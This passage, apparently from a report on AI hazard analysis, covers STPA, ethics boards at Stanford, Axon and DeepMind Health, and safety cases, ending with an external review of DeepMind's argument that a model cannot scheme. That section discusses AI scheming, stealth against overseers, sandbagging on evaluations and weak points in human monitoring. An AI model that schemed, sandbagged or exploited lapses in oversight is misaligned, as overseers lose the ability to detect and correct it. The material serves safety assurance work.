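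STPA analysts avoid the problem by not estimating likelihood. They record which hazards each unsafe action could lead to, so a team can start with the ones linked to the worst losses. But their tables wouldn't show whether the late refund happened twice a year or twice an hour, and the shop would need to know that before deciding how much to spend on fixing it.

### Time, money and access

STPA tables grow quickly. Rismani and colleagues advise beginners to draw a simple diagram with four or five control actions, and say that each unsafe action usually has at least two to five scenarios. If each of five control actions could be unsafe in four ways, the team would have 20 unsafe actions and 40 to 100 scenarios to write for its first diagram.

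Mylius replies that a company can start with the losses it cares about most and reuse much of the work for later products. The main example is a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". But the pilot dealt with the reliability of online services, and harms from AI may be harder to trace. Mylius also expected language models to take over some of the work, because STPA breaks it into small, well-defined tasks. Models have improved a lot since then and could probably draft the table of unsafe actions, but someone would still have to find out how the support staff really handle a claim.

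Few companies seem to do this kind of analysis. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people whose work involved the hazards of complex systems. Only one described a formal process that the company tracked, and it was hard to keep up with as the product changed. Another had tried a new method at a company, which liked the thinking it encouraged but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Teams kept their records in spreadsheets, in one case because the company wouldn't pay for specialised software.

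Interviewees told Martelaro and colleagues that some companies had been discouraged from examining hazards because they might later be held responsible for them. The subject was sensitive enough that two interviewees asked to see the questions in advance. The researchers approached 37 people to get eight interviews, so the accounts may not be typical.

An analysis of the whole system also needs people who know different parts of it. One interviewee said that colleagues usually left a designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". A systems engineer complained that other engineers kept details from the safety team because they thought the team wasn't technical enough. At the shop, the late refund would be hard to find without someone from support and someone who knows the payment system.

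Many of the practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed already knew a method like FMEA, but parts of STPA were new to them. They thought both methods would give their work a useful structure, though one product manager said companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" to use them. The practitioners were giving first impressions after an introduction of about five minutes to each method.

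In their study of image generators, Rismani and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that people who know one part of the system well carry out the FMEA and people with an overview carry out the STPA. They would start the STPA first, because changing how parts of a system work together is often harder than changing a single part. For the shop, that would mean settling the refund deadlines before anyone fine-tunes how the agent reads the policy.

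### The analyst's picture of the system

Both methods depend on an accurate description of the system. An analyst who leaves the 30-day limit off the diagram won't find the late refund, however carefully they fill in the tables. The official rules may also differ from what people do. If support staff routinely phone a friend in the payments team to push late refunds through, the diagram will show a hazard that rarely causes harm. Once the friend leaves, customers will start losing money even though nothing on the diagram has changed.

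Arrows for control and feedback also leave out much of how people work together, such as joint decisions and social pressure. One ethicist told Rismani and colleagues that analysts end up "choosing proxies for social phenomena" and that the proxies would be insufficient. Other participants wondered how either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. The PHASE guidelines narrow the analysis to one use, such as making a storyboard, so other uses need separate analyses.

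Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds do the work and compare their lists, so that the results depend less on one person. The image study, the three PHASE cases and Mylius's demonstration each had one main analyst, so they can't show how far two people using STPA on the same system would agree. If two analysts at the shop produced very different lists, the company would learn that it needed both, and perhaps a third.

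### Advocates testing their own method

Much of the evidence for STPA comes from people with a stake in it. Leveson led the comparison with the aviation process. John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, also co-wrote the account of the Google pilot and commented on a draft of Mylius's paper. The Stuttgart research group that ran the experiment included a developer of STPA software and hypothesized that STPA would do best. The PHASE cases come from the researchers who wrote the guidelines.

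This doesn't make the findings wrong, and people who know a method well are more likely to use it properly. But they may also put more effort into it than into the alternative, or notice its successes more readily. The claim about the four incidents at Google is especially hard to check, since it depends on what engineers would have done with a warning they never received.

Mylius recommends that AI companies run their own pilots, in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat, record the hours it takes and compare the results with the hazards the company had already identified. This would show whether STPA finds hazards the company had missed, but extra hours of any kind of review might also find some. A fairer pilot would give a second team the same number of hours to continue with the company's usual method.

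### Whether to build the system at all

Rismani and colleagues point out that neither FMEA nor STPA can settle whether something is "a good technology for society". In their example, analysts could make software that classifies people by gender slightly safer, but they couldn't resolve the objection to automating that judgement at all. The shop's analysts similarly assume that software should decide who gets a refund. They can move a deadline or add a line to a report, but someone with broader responsibilities has to decide whether customers should have to argue with an agent about their money.

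## Setting the remit of an ethics board

Some organisations ask an ethics board to help decide whether a project should go ahead. The board's remit, or terms of reference, sets out which projects it reviews, which harms it may consider and what it can do about them. Suppose a team wants to build a sensor that detects stress in office workers. A board whose remit is to protect research volunteers would ask whether the people testing the sensor had agreed to take part and who could see their data. A board with a wider remit could also ask what an employer might do with the finished product.

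### Volunteers or society

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) has to approve most federally funded research on people. eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* requires members to weigh the risks to subjects against the benefits, and to check consent, privacy and the fair selection of subjects. But members should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as its effects on public policy. In a study of a stress sensor, for example, an IRB could object to careless storage of the volunteers' readings, but what employers do with the sensor years later is outside its remit.

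Much AI research never reaches an IRB. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) explains that Stanford and many other universities don't count a study of an algorithm as research on human subjects. The IRB's remit therefore excludes whole projects, as well as some of the harms that the remaining projects could cause.

In practice, IRBs look a little more widely than the rule suggests. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, reports that IRBs regularly consider risks to people who are not subjects, such as the sexual partner of someone in a vaccine trial. The committee thinks they should, and that these risks include harm to communities from a study's findings. But it acknowledges that research on data that can't identify anyone may get no IRB review,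 even if the findings could harm a group.

Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover what IRBs leave out. According to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the idea came from an email from the philosopher Debra Satz, who remarked that IRBs focus on risks to human subjects rather than to human society. Researchers who want a grant from the university's AI institute must describe their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also name principles for reducing those risks and show how their design follows them. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal that the institute wants to fund. These reviewers can ask for changes, and the institute releases no money until the review is complete.

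One of the first projects was a stress sensor for workplaces. The researchers recognised that repressive governments and oppressive employers might use it for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked which design features would reduce the risk. The researchers first replied with plans to protect their data, then promised to explain the sensor's privacy protections in every paper they published. The panel accepted this, although these explanations wouldn't stop an employer from buying a less private version.

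### What the Stanford panels raised

In its first year, the review covered six large grants and 35 small ones. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the concerns in the 35 small proposals by theme. These were the most common:

| Concern | Proposals where researchers raised it | Proposals where the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Data, participants or intended users leave some people out | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
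| Affected people have no part in design or use | 13 | 8 |
| Someone could misuse the technology | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to a whole population, such as job losses | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

For 26 of the 35 proposals, panels raised at least one issue that the researchers had not mentioned. The researchers and the panels were answering the same question, so this result can't be credited to the wider remit. It shows how much a second set of readers can add, especially readers from other fields. To measure the effect of the remit, Stanford would have had to give some panels the narrower IRB question about the same proposals.

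The interviews suggest what researchers would have considered without the review. Bernstein and colleagues interviewed 16 of them afterwards. Ten said they often or increasingly dealt with research ethics, but when asked what that involved, only three of the 16 mentioned anything beyond an IRB's scope. Many also focused on IRB concerns when they filled in the new form. One team developing a robotic device, for example, discussed how to keep it from injuring people in the laboratory.

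Small changes to the form seem to have mattered too. In early statements, researchers tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so Stanford began requiring them to say how they would reduce it. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, describes a later case in which a team was developing software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While using the sample risks on the form, the team realised that someone could use the software to design poisons. The panel pressed for stronger safeguards than the researchers had proposed. The researchers then consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back to the panel for more help.

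By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. In the first year, researchers or panels raised misuse in at most 18 of the 35 small proposals, or 51%. AI became more capable in the meantime, but Stanford also added common concerns to its form, so some of the increase may come from better prompts on the form.

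### How many projects changed

In Bernstein and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents thought the review had influenced the design of their project. The interviews suggest that fewer made definite changes.

| Effect on the project | Interviewees (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Named a concrete change | 4 |
| Too early to name one, but expected the review to influence the project | 6 |
| Saw no change | 5 |
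| Could have changed, but the data were already collected | 1 |

Two of the four teams described major changes. One team studying well-being in buildings considered making privacy its main research question, with buildings as one application. The other two teams changed how they worked with local experts or how they dealt with privacy and misuse.

These are the researchers' own accounts, and nobody recorded their plans or attitudes beforehand. Twelve of the 35 lead researchers didn't answer the survey, and a few participants had applied for the grant partly because of the ethics review. The panels eventually supported all 41 projects, so there is no evidence from the first year of what happens when a panel refuses support. Some researchers may also have made changes because the money depended on finishing the review, whatever they thought of the question.

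### Axon and face recognition

Axon, which makes Tasers and many of the body cameras that American police wear, set up an ethics board in 2018. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board's role was to advise on AI-powered policing products, "not to formally approve particular products". Axon promised to let members discuss the pros and cons of any new AI application or police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks, and to explain its algorithms and training data to them.

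In an open letter in April 2018, about 40 civil rights and technology groups urged Axon's new ethics board to widen its remit to all of the company's digital products. They cited Axon Citizen, which lets the public send tips and evidence to the police and could amplify racial bias even without AI. The board later concluded that it had neither the time nor the expertise to examine every product. It concentrated on AI and received only a short briefing on a new Taser and a new body camera. Even if members asked good questions about AI, a hazard in either of those products could have gone unmentioned.

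Within its chosen area, the board asked broad questions. Members insisted that Axon's real customer was the community, not the police department. They looked first for the benefits of a proposed use, and could reject it at that stage if they found none. They then asked whether people could misuse the product, whether it would lead to more arrests for minor offences, and whether a crisis might tempt the police to expand its use. For example, face recognition could help officers find violent suspects with outstanding arrest warrants. But members pointed out that most open warrants in the United States are for low-level offences, and that the databases have large racial disparities. An engineer who tested only how well the software matched faces would not have found this problem.

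In June 2019 Axon's ethics board concluded that face recognition was too unreliable to justify its use on body cameras. The technology made more errors with women, young people and people of colour, and even an accurate system would make it easier to track where people go. The board asked Axon not to develop face-matching products. Axon agreed, according to *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*, published by the Policing Project, the New York University centre that supplied the board's staff.

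This is the clearest case of the board getting what it asked for, but Axon may have given up little. The company had told board members that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product. Giving up a future option would usually be easier than cancelling a product with a budget and a launch date.

The agreement lasted about six years. In December 2025, Sentinel Colorado carried an Associated Press report that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon cameras that check faces against watch lists of about 7,000 people. The roughly 50 officers who took part did not learn of any matches during their shifts, and staff analysed the results later. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called the trial early research and argued that the technology had become much more accurate. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025),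 Smith wrote that Axon had paused in 2019 because the technology "was not ready for responsible use".

The 2018 letter called live face recognition on body cameras unethical whatever its accuracy, but the board left open the possibility of using it. The board said the technology should not be used at least until it worked far better and equally well for every group, and that members would then consider whether it could ever be justified. A company that believes it has met the accuracy condition can treat the question as settled and skip that later review. By 2025 most of the board's members had resigned and could no longer return to the question as they had promised. Barry Friedman, a former chair, criticised the trial for its lack of transparency and public debate. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin.

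### The drone that the board did review

In May 2022 the board considered Axon's proposal for a small pilot of a Taser mounted on a drone, which police would use only when it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. Members voted 8 to 4 against the pilot, although the majority knew that Axon was willing to add safeguards. According to Policing Project's *Project ION Key Takeaways*, the majority were concerned, among other things, that police would use force more often and would deploy the drones disproportionately against Black people and other marginalised groups. A literature review that the board had commissioned found mixed evidence on whether Tasers increase the use of force.

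A few weeks later, after a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The company would place them in schools and other public buildings in advance, surrounded by cameras that could stream live video. The board had considered a drone that a police officer would use in place of a gun. It had never evaluated the system Smith announced, as the Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION* notes.

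Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before the announcement. They objected to the constant surveillance, which they had warned against for years, and thought the drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Axon had halted the project. Smith had defended the announcement as a contribution to public debate about school safety.

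A wider remit would not have helped here. Axon had already promised to let the board discuss the school drone, because it was a new police technology with obvious ethical risks, but Smith announced it anyway. The resignation statement gives only one side of the dispute, but the company's promise and the vote are clear enough. The board's members could only advise, like many ethics staff who can name a problem but not fix it.

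A better-worded remit might still have made the breach harder. Axon could have agreed that any new place, purpose or group of users would count as a new proposal, even if the hardware stayed the same. An employee drafting the announcement would then only have needed to ask whether the board had seen a version for schools.

Axon's current advisers have a narrower remit. In 2022, the company set up its Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, made up of community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the United States and Britain. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council evaluates "a limited number of early stage products per year". If Axon's managers alone choose which products to submit, the council can't raise hazards in the ones they leave out.

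### DeepMind Health's open remit

DeepMind Health, part of the Google-owned AI company DeepMind, worked with hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. When DeepMind Health launched in February 2016, it announced a panel of independent reviewers. DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017) describes their remit as the freedom to ask any question, explore any area and reach their own conclusions. The panel had its own budget, full access and no non-disclosure agreements, as the head of the Royal Statistical Society noted with approval in comments published by the Science Media Centre.

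The panel's first report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017) lists nine reviewers, including the chair, Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. According to King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, the reviewers asked in 2017 about data governance and how the company dealt with patients and others. In 2018 they also asked about its business model, its relationship with Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the evidence that its products helped patients. Lovett, in *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat*, reports that they also worried DeepMind could monopolise its industry.

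A hospital could test every screen of an app for errors without ever asking whether it was becoming dependent on one supplier. The reviewers could ask this because their remit wasn't limited to products. That remit was the same for both reports, though, so it can't explain why the business model became a topic in 2018. By then the reviewers had more experience of the company, and Lovett also mentions a *New Scientist* investigation that had raised questions about it.

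Dominic King of DeepMind Health responded by welcoming the panel's "robust challenges". In November 2018, five months after the second report, news came that Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to patients at risk, would move to Google Health UK along with the team behind it. Royal Free London, the hospital trust that had worked on the app, said the move would help the app grow. The reviewers had been free to ask about DeepMind's relationship with Alphabet and had identified it as a concern, but they had no say in the decision to move the team closer to Google.

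### Remit, independence, publicity and power

The three main boards differ in more than the questions they could ask, which makes it hard to say what caused their results.

| | Hazards it could raise | Independence | Publicity | Power over a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's review | Harm to society, groups within it and the world | Academics at the same university | Totals for all projects, few details of each | Holds up funding, but the funder has the final say |
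| Axon's first board | Ethical risks of AI and policing products | Outsiders who could accept fees from Axon | Public reports, with unreleased products kept confidential | Advice only |
| DeepMind Health's panel | Any | Outsiders with their own budget | Annual reports | Questions, investigation and public criticism |

Axon's board had much the same remit in 2019 and 2022, and no veto in either year. It raised serious hazards both times, but Axon accepted its advice only in 2019. The remit helps explain why members could discuss arrests for minor offences and the surveillance of schools, but not why Axon responded differently. A more likely reason is that Axon had less to give up in 2019, when it had no face-matching product in development, than in 2022, when its chief executive strongly supported the drone.

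Publicity seems to have influenced Axon in 2022. The company announced a more ambitious version of the drone despite the private vote, but halted the project at about the time the members resigned in public. The plan's other critics may have had as much influence. Axon was still interested in drones after the halt. It then bought a military drone maker, according to the full headline of The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

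Independence is harder to judge. Axon offered each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some declined the money or gave it away. Eight members still voted against the drone. Stanford's panellists were reviewing their own colleagues, so they wrote their first comments anonymously to avoid damaging working relationships. A company that used its own employees as reviewers could do the same.

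Members also need enough time and information to use their remit. At its first meetings, Axon's board spent so long listening to product presentations that it had little time for discussion. Members learned about one product shortly before they were due to discuss it. Axon then began sending short videos and documents in advance. The board also appointed a member to hear employees' concerns in confidence, so that it could learn about problems managers had left out of their presentations.

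### The boards that outsiders never hear about

People outside a company usually learn about its ethics board when something goes wrong. Suppose a board reviews 40 products in five years. It persuades the company to change 12 of them and drop three, then resigns over another. Newspapers would report the resignation, and someone who searched for evidence later might conclude the board had failed. People can also overrate a board, because a company can publish the one case in which it took the board's advice and omit the ten in which it didn't.

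Axon's confidentiality agreement allowed board members to discuss a technology once the company had made it public. If Axon never brought the technology to production, they had to keep it confidential. So if the board talked the company out of a dangerous idea early enough, the public might never learn about the idea or its hazard. In its 2019 report, the board said its deliberations appeared to have changed which products Axon develops, but it gave few examples that a reader could check. The resignation statement adds one, a tool Axon withdrew that collected data from social media.

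Hazards that a board misses are even less visible, because nobody publicizes a question that no member thought to ask. The Axon and DeepMind cases can therefore show that a remit allowed a board to raise a particular hazard, but not how often boards with similar remits do so. Stanford's evaluation is more useful for judging frequency because it covers all 35 small proposals, including those where the panel had little to add.

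A company could copy Stanford's method without revealing trade secrets. Each year it could publish how many proposals its board saw, how many the company held back, which kinds of hazard members raised and how many projects changed as a result. Outside readers would no longer have to rely on the disputes that reached the press, though they would still have to trust the company's definition of a change.

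### Proposals for wider review

Researchers at Stanford want other institutions to adopt parts of their approach. In its submission to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American research, Stanford HAI suggested extending the section of the grant application where applicants describe how their work could benefit society. Applicants would also have to describe how it could cause harm. The foundation could add one or two reviewers with relevant expertise to its panels, which may take less time than creating a separate board.

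Companies seldom give their own teams grants, but they decide which teams get staff. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could link an ethics review to approval for new employees or interns. A team that wanted two more engineers for the stress sensor would first have to answer the board's questions about employers. Like other compulsory reviews, this one would reach teams that would never volunteer, but a team that already had enough engineers could avoid it. The company would need another trigger for such a team, such as a request for customer data.

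The groups that wrote to Axon's board argued that an ethics process would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities, including survivors of police violence. They also proposed contracts that would let Axon withdraw a product from a police force that misused it. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited to join the board declined, some of them because of the confidentiality agreement. The board regretted losing their knowledge. A company that gives its board a broad remit may still miss hazards that the best-informed critics know about if those critics can't accept its conditions for joining.

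## Writing and challenging a safety case

A safety case requires a company to write down why it considers a system safe enough and then defend its reasons, whereas an ethics board usually has to ask the company why a project should go ahead. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie the argument to a given context, so a case for letting a company's own engineers use a model would not cover selling it to hospitals.

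Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for much longer than AI companies have. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI developers to write and share them.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The online shop with the refund agent might want to show that the agent won't reveal one customer's records to another. Its safety case could begin like this:

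| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent won't reveal a customer's records to anyone else |
| Argument | The agent can open only the account of the customer who has logged in, so it has no other records to reveal |
| Evidence | Testers tried 500 times to make it open another account and failed every time |

A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these parts. If a customer complains that the agent gave them a stranger's address, the complaint contradicts the claim. If the testers used last month's version of the agent, the evidence is weaker than it looks. A colleague might also point out that the agent reads emails from couriers, which sometimes contain other customers' addresses. The agent could reveal one of those addresses without opening the wrong account, so the argument would fail even if all 500 tests were sound.

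The shop can respond by showing that the defeater is mistaken, collecting better evidence, changing the agent or narrowing the claim. It can also accept the remaining risk, as long as someone records how large it is and why it is acceptable.

The argument in the table is an "inability" argument, because the shop says the agent can't do the harmful thing. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish this from two other kinds. In a "control" argument, the agent is able to reveal a record, but something else, such as a filter on its replies, would stop it. In a "trustworthiness" argument, the agent is able to do it and nothing would stop it, but the developer has grounds to trust that it won't. Each kind raises different doubts, so someone challenging an inability argument would look for abilities the tests missed, while someone challenging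 a control argument would try to get past the filter.

### "Argue that this is safe" or "find how this is unsafe"

If the shop asks an employee to argue that the agent is safe, the employee will probably collect the access rules and test results, match them to the claims and stop when every claim has some support. An employee asked to find out how a stranger could read a customer's records has no such stopping point. They might start with the stranger and consider stolen passwords, couples who share an account or the courier emails. The two employees could be equally honest and careful and still spend the week looking in different places.

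Writing the argument can also reveal hazards. An employee who has to explain why access to one account means access to only one customer's records may remember the emails. But they will notice the hazard only if they set out to test the claim, and their launch date may depend on its being true.

A company can go through the whole procedure of writing a safety case and still miss the hazard it was meant to find. In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but in the Nimrod Review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented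 the loss. This is one disaster, and he also blamed wider failures of organisation and leadership.

Leveson, who developed STPA, has warned that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence of what we already believe. Leveson recommends reversing the task and trying to show that the system is unsafe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) takes this advice from Leveson's 2012 book and calls it "a powerful technique". Neither that paper nor the Nimrod inquiry compared reviewers randomly assigned to the two tasks, so the argument for reversing the task rests on reasoning and experience.

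### Planning the search for defeaters

A company can give different people different instructions. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers have blind spots about their own systems, and suggest giving other people, inside and outside the company, the explicit goal of finding flaws in the developers' reasoning. They call the outsiders "safety-case red-teamers". The developers argue that the system is safe, the challengers dispute this, and the developers must answer before anyone approves a release.

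They also tried to calculate how confident a decision-maker could be in an argument. Using part of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold, they found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each component. If the components are independent, the calculation is:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

A team that was 95% sure of each of seven components would be only about 70% sure of the whole argument (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70), so even a defeater that seems minor can matter. This result applies to arguments in which every part has to hold, and developers might do better with several separate arguments for the same claim. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach 99.3% confidence in judgements about future events. They found the exercise more useful for improving the argument than for producing a number.

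Determined challengers will always find more to doubt, so a company also needs a way to decide which doubts to deal with first. Barrett and colleagues suggest considering how much each defeater would reduce confidence, whether it would break the logic, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. They worked this out on an example but didn't test whether a company that uses challengers finds more hazards than one that doesn't.

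### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, where an AI covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They focused on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, but the case is still useful because an outside team later examined it in unusual detail.

The top-level claim was that the model, as deployed inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from its developers' intentions. The argument had two premises:

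- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness.
- The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as who is monitoring it. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so DeepMind doesn't have to prove that the model has good goals. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests of both abilities.

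The argument is easy to follow, which makes it easier to challenge. The outside reviewers praised DeepMind for stating its reasoning, making the tests public and listing some defeaters itself. They could criticise the argument in such detail only because DeepMind had published it.

### Six reviewers and four person-months

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in all. They had expertise in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

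According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers began by studying Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking safety cases. Each then read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts, without a set procedure. Over the next six weeks, they did a structured analysis. They checked the safety case's scope and logic, described the system, and mapped ways it could cause severe harm. They also weighed DeepMind's evidence and wrote three "counter-cases", arguments that the safety case might not justify deployment.

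The structured analysis produced detailed versions of several concerns:

| What the reviewers did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Looked for the boundary of the system | DeepMind didn't specify whether its claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could have meant DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. |
| Looked for a hazard analysis | DeepMind described three kinds of sabotage, but published no structured list of hazards with causes and severities, and no argument that the three were enough. |
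| Mapped routes to severe harm | Ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without any misalignment. |
| Wrote a counter-case about the company | DeepMind offered tests of the model, but no assurance about the processes and organisation around it. |

The boundary affects almost everything else in the safety case. A model that a few researchers use to summarise papers has fewer ways to cause harm than the same model with access to the code behind Search or Android. The reviewers couldn't tell which deployment DeepMind meant, so they couldn't judge how much evidence was enough.

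The reviewers had similar trouble with "severe harm", which DeepMind's paper doesn't define. DeepMind had said in another paper that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers thought DeepMind still had to say what its own claim covered. In the meantime, they used a definition based on government and legal sources: more than $1 billion in economic damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

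DeepMind also expected its argument to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but didn't tie this to anything measurable. The reviewers objected that customers want models that plan well and understand their circumstances, so during those months DeepMind would be working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the argument depended on.

### A counterexample from ordinary software

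DeepMind based its first premise partly on a comparison with employees. People under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill. The reviewers looked for cases where someone had caused severe harm without hiding anything.

They found two cases. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which by one estimate could have cost the British economy up to £2.3 billion. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both, people had access to an important system and the ordinary controls failed.

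The Knight Capital loss is a weak counterexample because it was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike is a stronger one, and it shows that DeepMind's premise about people under ordinary oversight is false as written. DeepMind could repair the premise by limiting it to deliberate sabotage, since a saboteur who makes no effort to hide may be easier to catch than someone who makes an honest mistake. But DeepMind would then need a separate argument for severe accidents and would have to narrow its top-level claim.

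A reviewer who only checked whether DeepMind's tests were well designed could have missed this, because good tests of stealth don't show whether stealth is necessary.

### How far the tests supported the claim

The reviewers also asked how much more likely DeepMind's test results would be if the model lacked each ability than if it had the ability. A model that fails a well-designed stealth test probably can't do that task, but it may still be able to hide something in a real workplace, where it has more time, more tools or a different task.

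For both stealth and situational awareness, they judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. One reason for the weak support was that DeepMind had no proof that the model hadn't sandbagged, or deliberately done worse on the tests than it could. The two people who weighed the evidence found that the exercise made them think harder, but they didn't find its outputs directly useful. They left out numerical scores because the probabilities would have been too subjective.

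In a counter-case about oversight, the reviewers questioned the comparison with employees on other grounds. Copies of a model can work faster than people, make the same mistake at the same time and produce more output than anyone can read. The people overseeing them may also get tired of alerts or trust the model too readily. DeepMind had already raised some related doubts but hadn't explained why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

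### Four doubts that went no further

At the end, the reviewers went back to the notes from their first, unstructured reading. Four significant doubts had never been developed:

- DeepMind asked whether the model could scheme, but not how inclined it was to do so.
- It treated the ability as all or nothing, although a model might be able to scheme in some situations and not in others.
- A model might not need stealth if nobody was monitoring it effectively.
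- DeepMind called its argument an inability argument, but its discussion of human oversight suggested a control argument.

These points aren't trivial. If DeepMind was really making a control argument, for example, the reviewers should have spent more of their time on whether the oversight worked. The doubt about monitoring is also directly relevant to the first premise. The reviewers said they might have developed these points with more time, but time was short partly because they had so many planned steps to finish. A structured review can therefore leave out hazards that someone has already noticed. A company could spend an hour or two at the end rereading the first notes, while there is still time to follow them up.

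The review can't support crediting the concerns in the table to structure and these four to free reading. The reviewers had studied the method a week before their first reading, and reported that many of the later findings were already "immediately evident" on that reading, at least across the whole team. They published the four leftover doubts but not the full list, so outsiders can't tell which concerns appeared only after the structured work. Reviewers with more experience in AI, its testing and safety assurance noticed more on the first reading.

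Robin Bloomfield, who helped create Assurance 2.0, also helped design the review, and the team judged its own work a success. The review shows that outsiders can find important gaps in a published safety case, even with little help from the developer. It is unknown how much the method contributed, because no second group spent four person-months reading and arguing without it.

The reviewers may also have applied the wrong standard. They assessed the argument as support for a decision to deploy a model, but they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it that way or intended it as research. Some of the gaps would be much less serious in a research paper. The reviewers said that the gaps reflected the state of the field and were not unique to DeepMind.

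Four person-months of work would be a lot for a company that wants to release a model next month. The reviewers said that with closer contact, they could have rejected the document early and asked for the missing system description and hazard analysis instead of reconstructing them. A company could avoid much of this work by sending reviewers those two documents at the start.

### Which risks the frameworks cover

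AI companies usually decide which risks need a formal argument by writing a policy, called a safety framework, before they assess a particular model. DeepMind's framework, as the reviewers described it, sets capability thresholds for misuse, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for misalignment. Harms from honest mistakes and from interactions between several AI systems fall outside those categories, although DeepMind discusses both elsewhere. It is also unclear where to classify a hazard that combines two categories, such as a person misusing a scheming model.

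Anthropic's 2025 policy left more for the writers of a safety case to decide. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of companies' policies from that year, it called for "an affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. The writers have to look for the risks themselves, but only for risks from misaligned models, and they are still arguing that the model is safe.

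A fixed category can also prompt a company to act. When OpenAI assessed Astra, it already had a Critical level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. So nobody had to argue about whether such an ability deserved stronger safeguards.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines a list with an open search. Companies that sign it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to identify other large-scale risks to society, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. This process is meant to address the main weakness of a fixed list, but a company might still put most of its effort into the four named risks, much as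 people in the fault-tree experiment gave too little weight to causes left off the tree. Regulators could check this by asking each company how many other risks it considered and why it rejected them.

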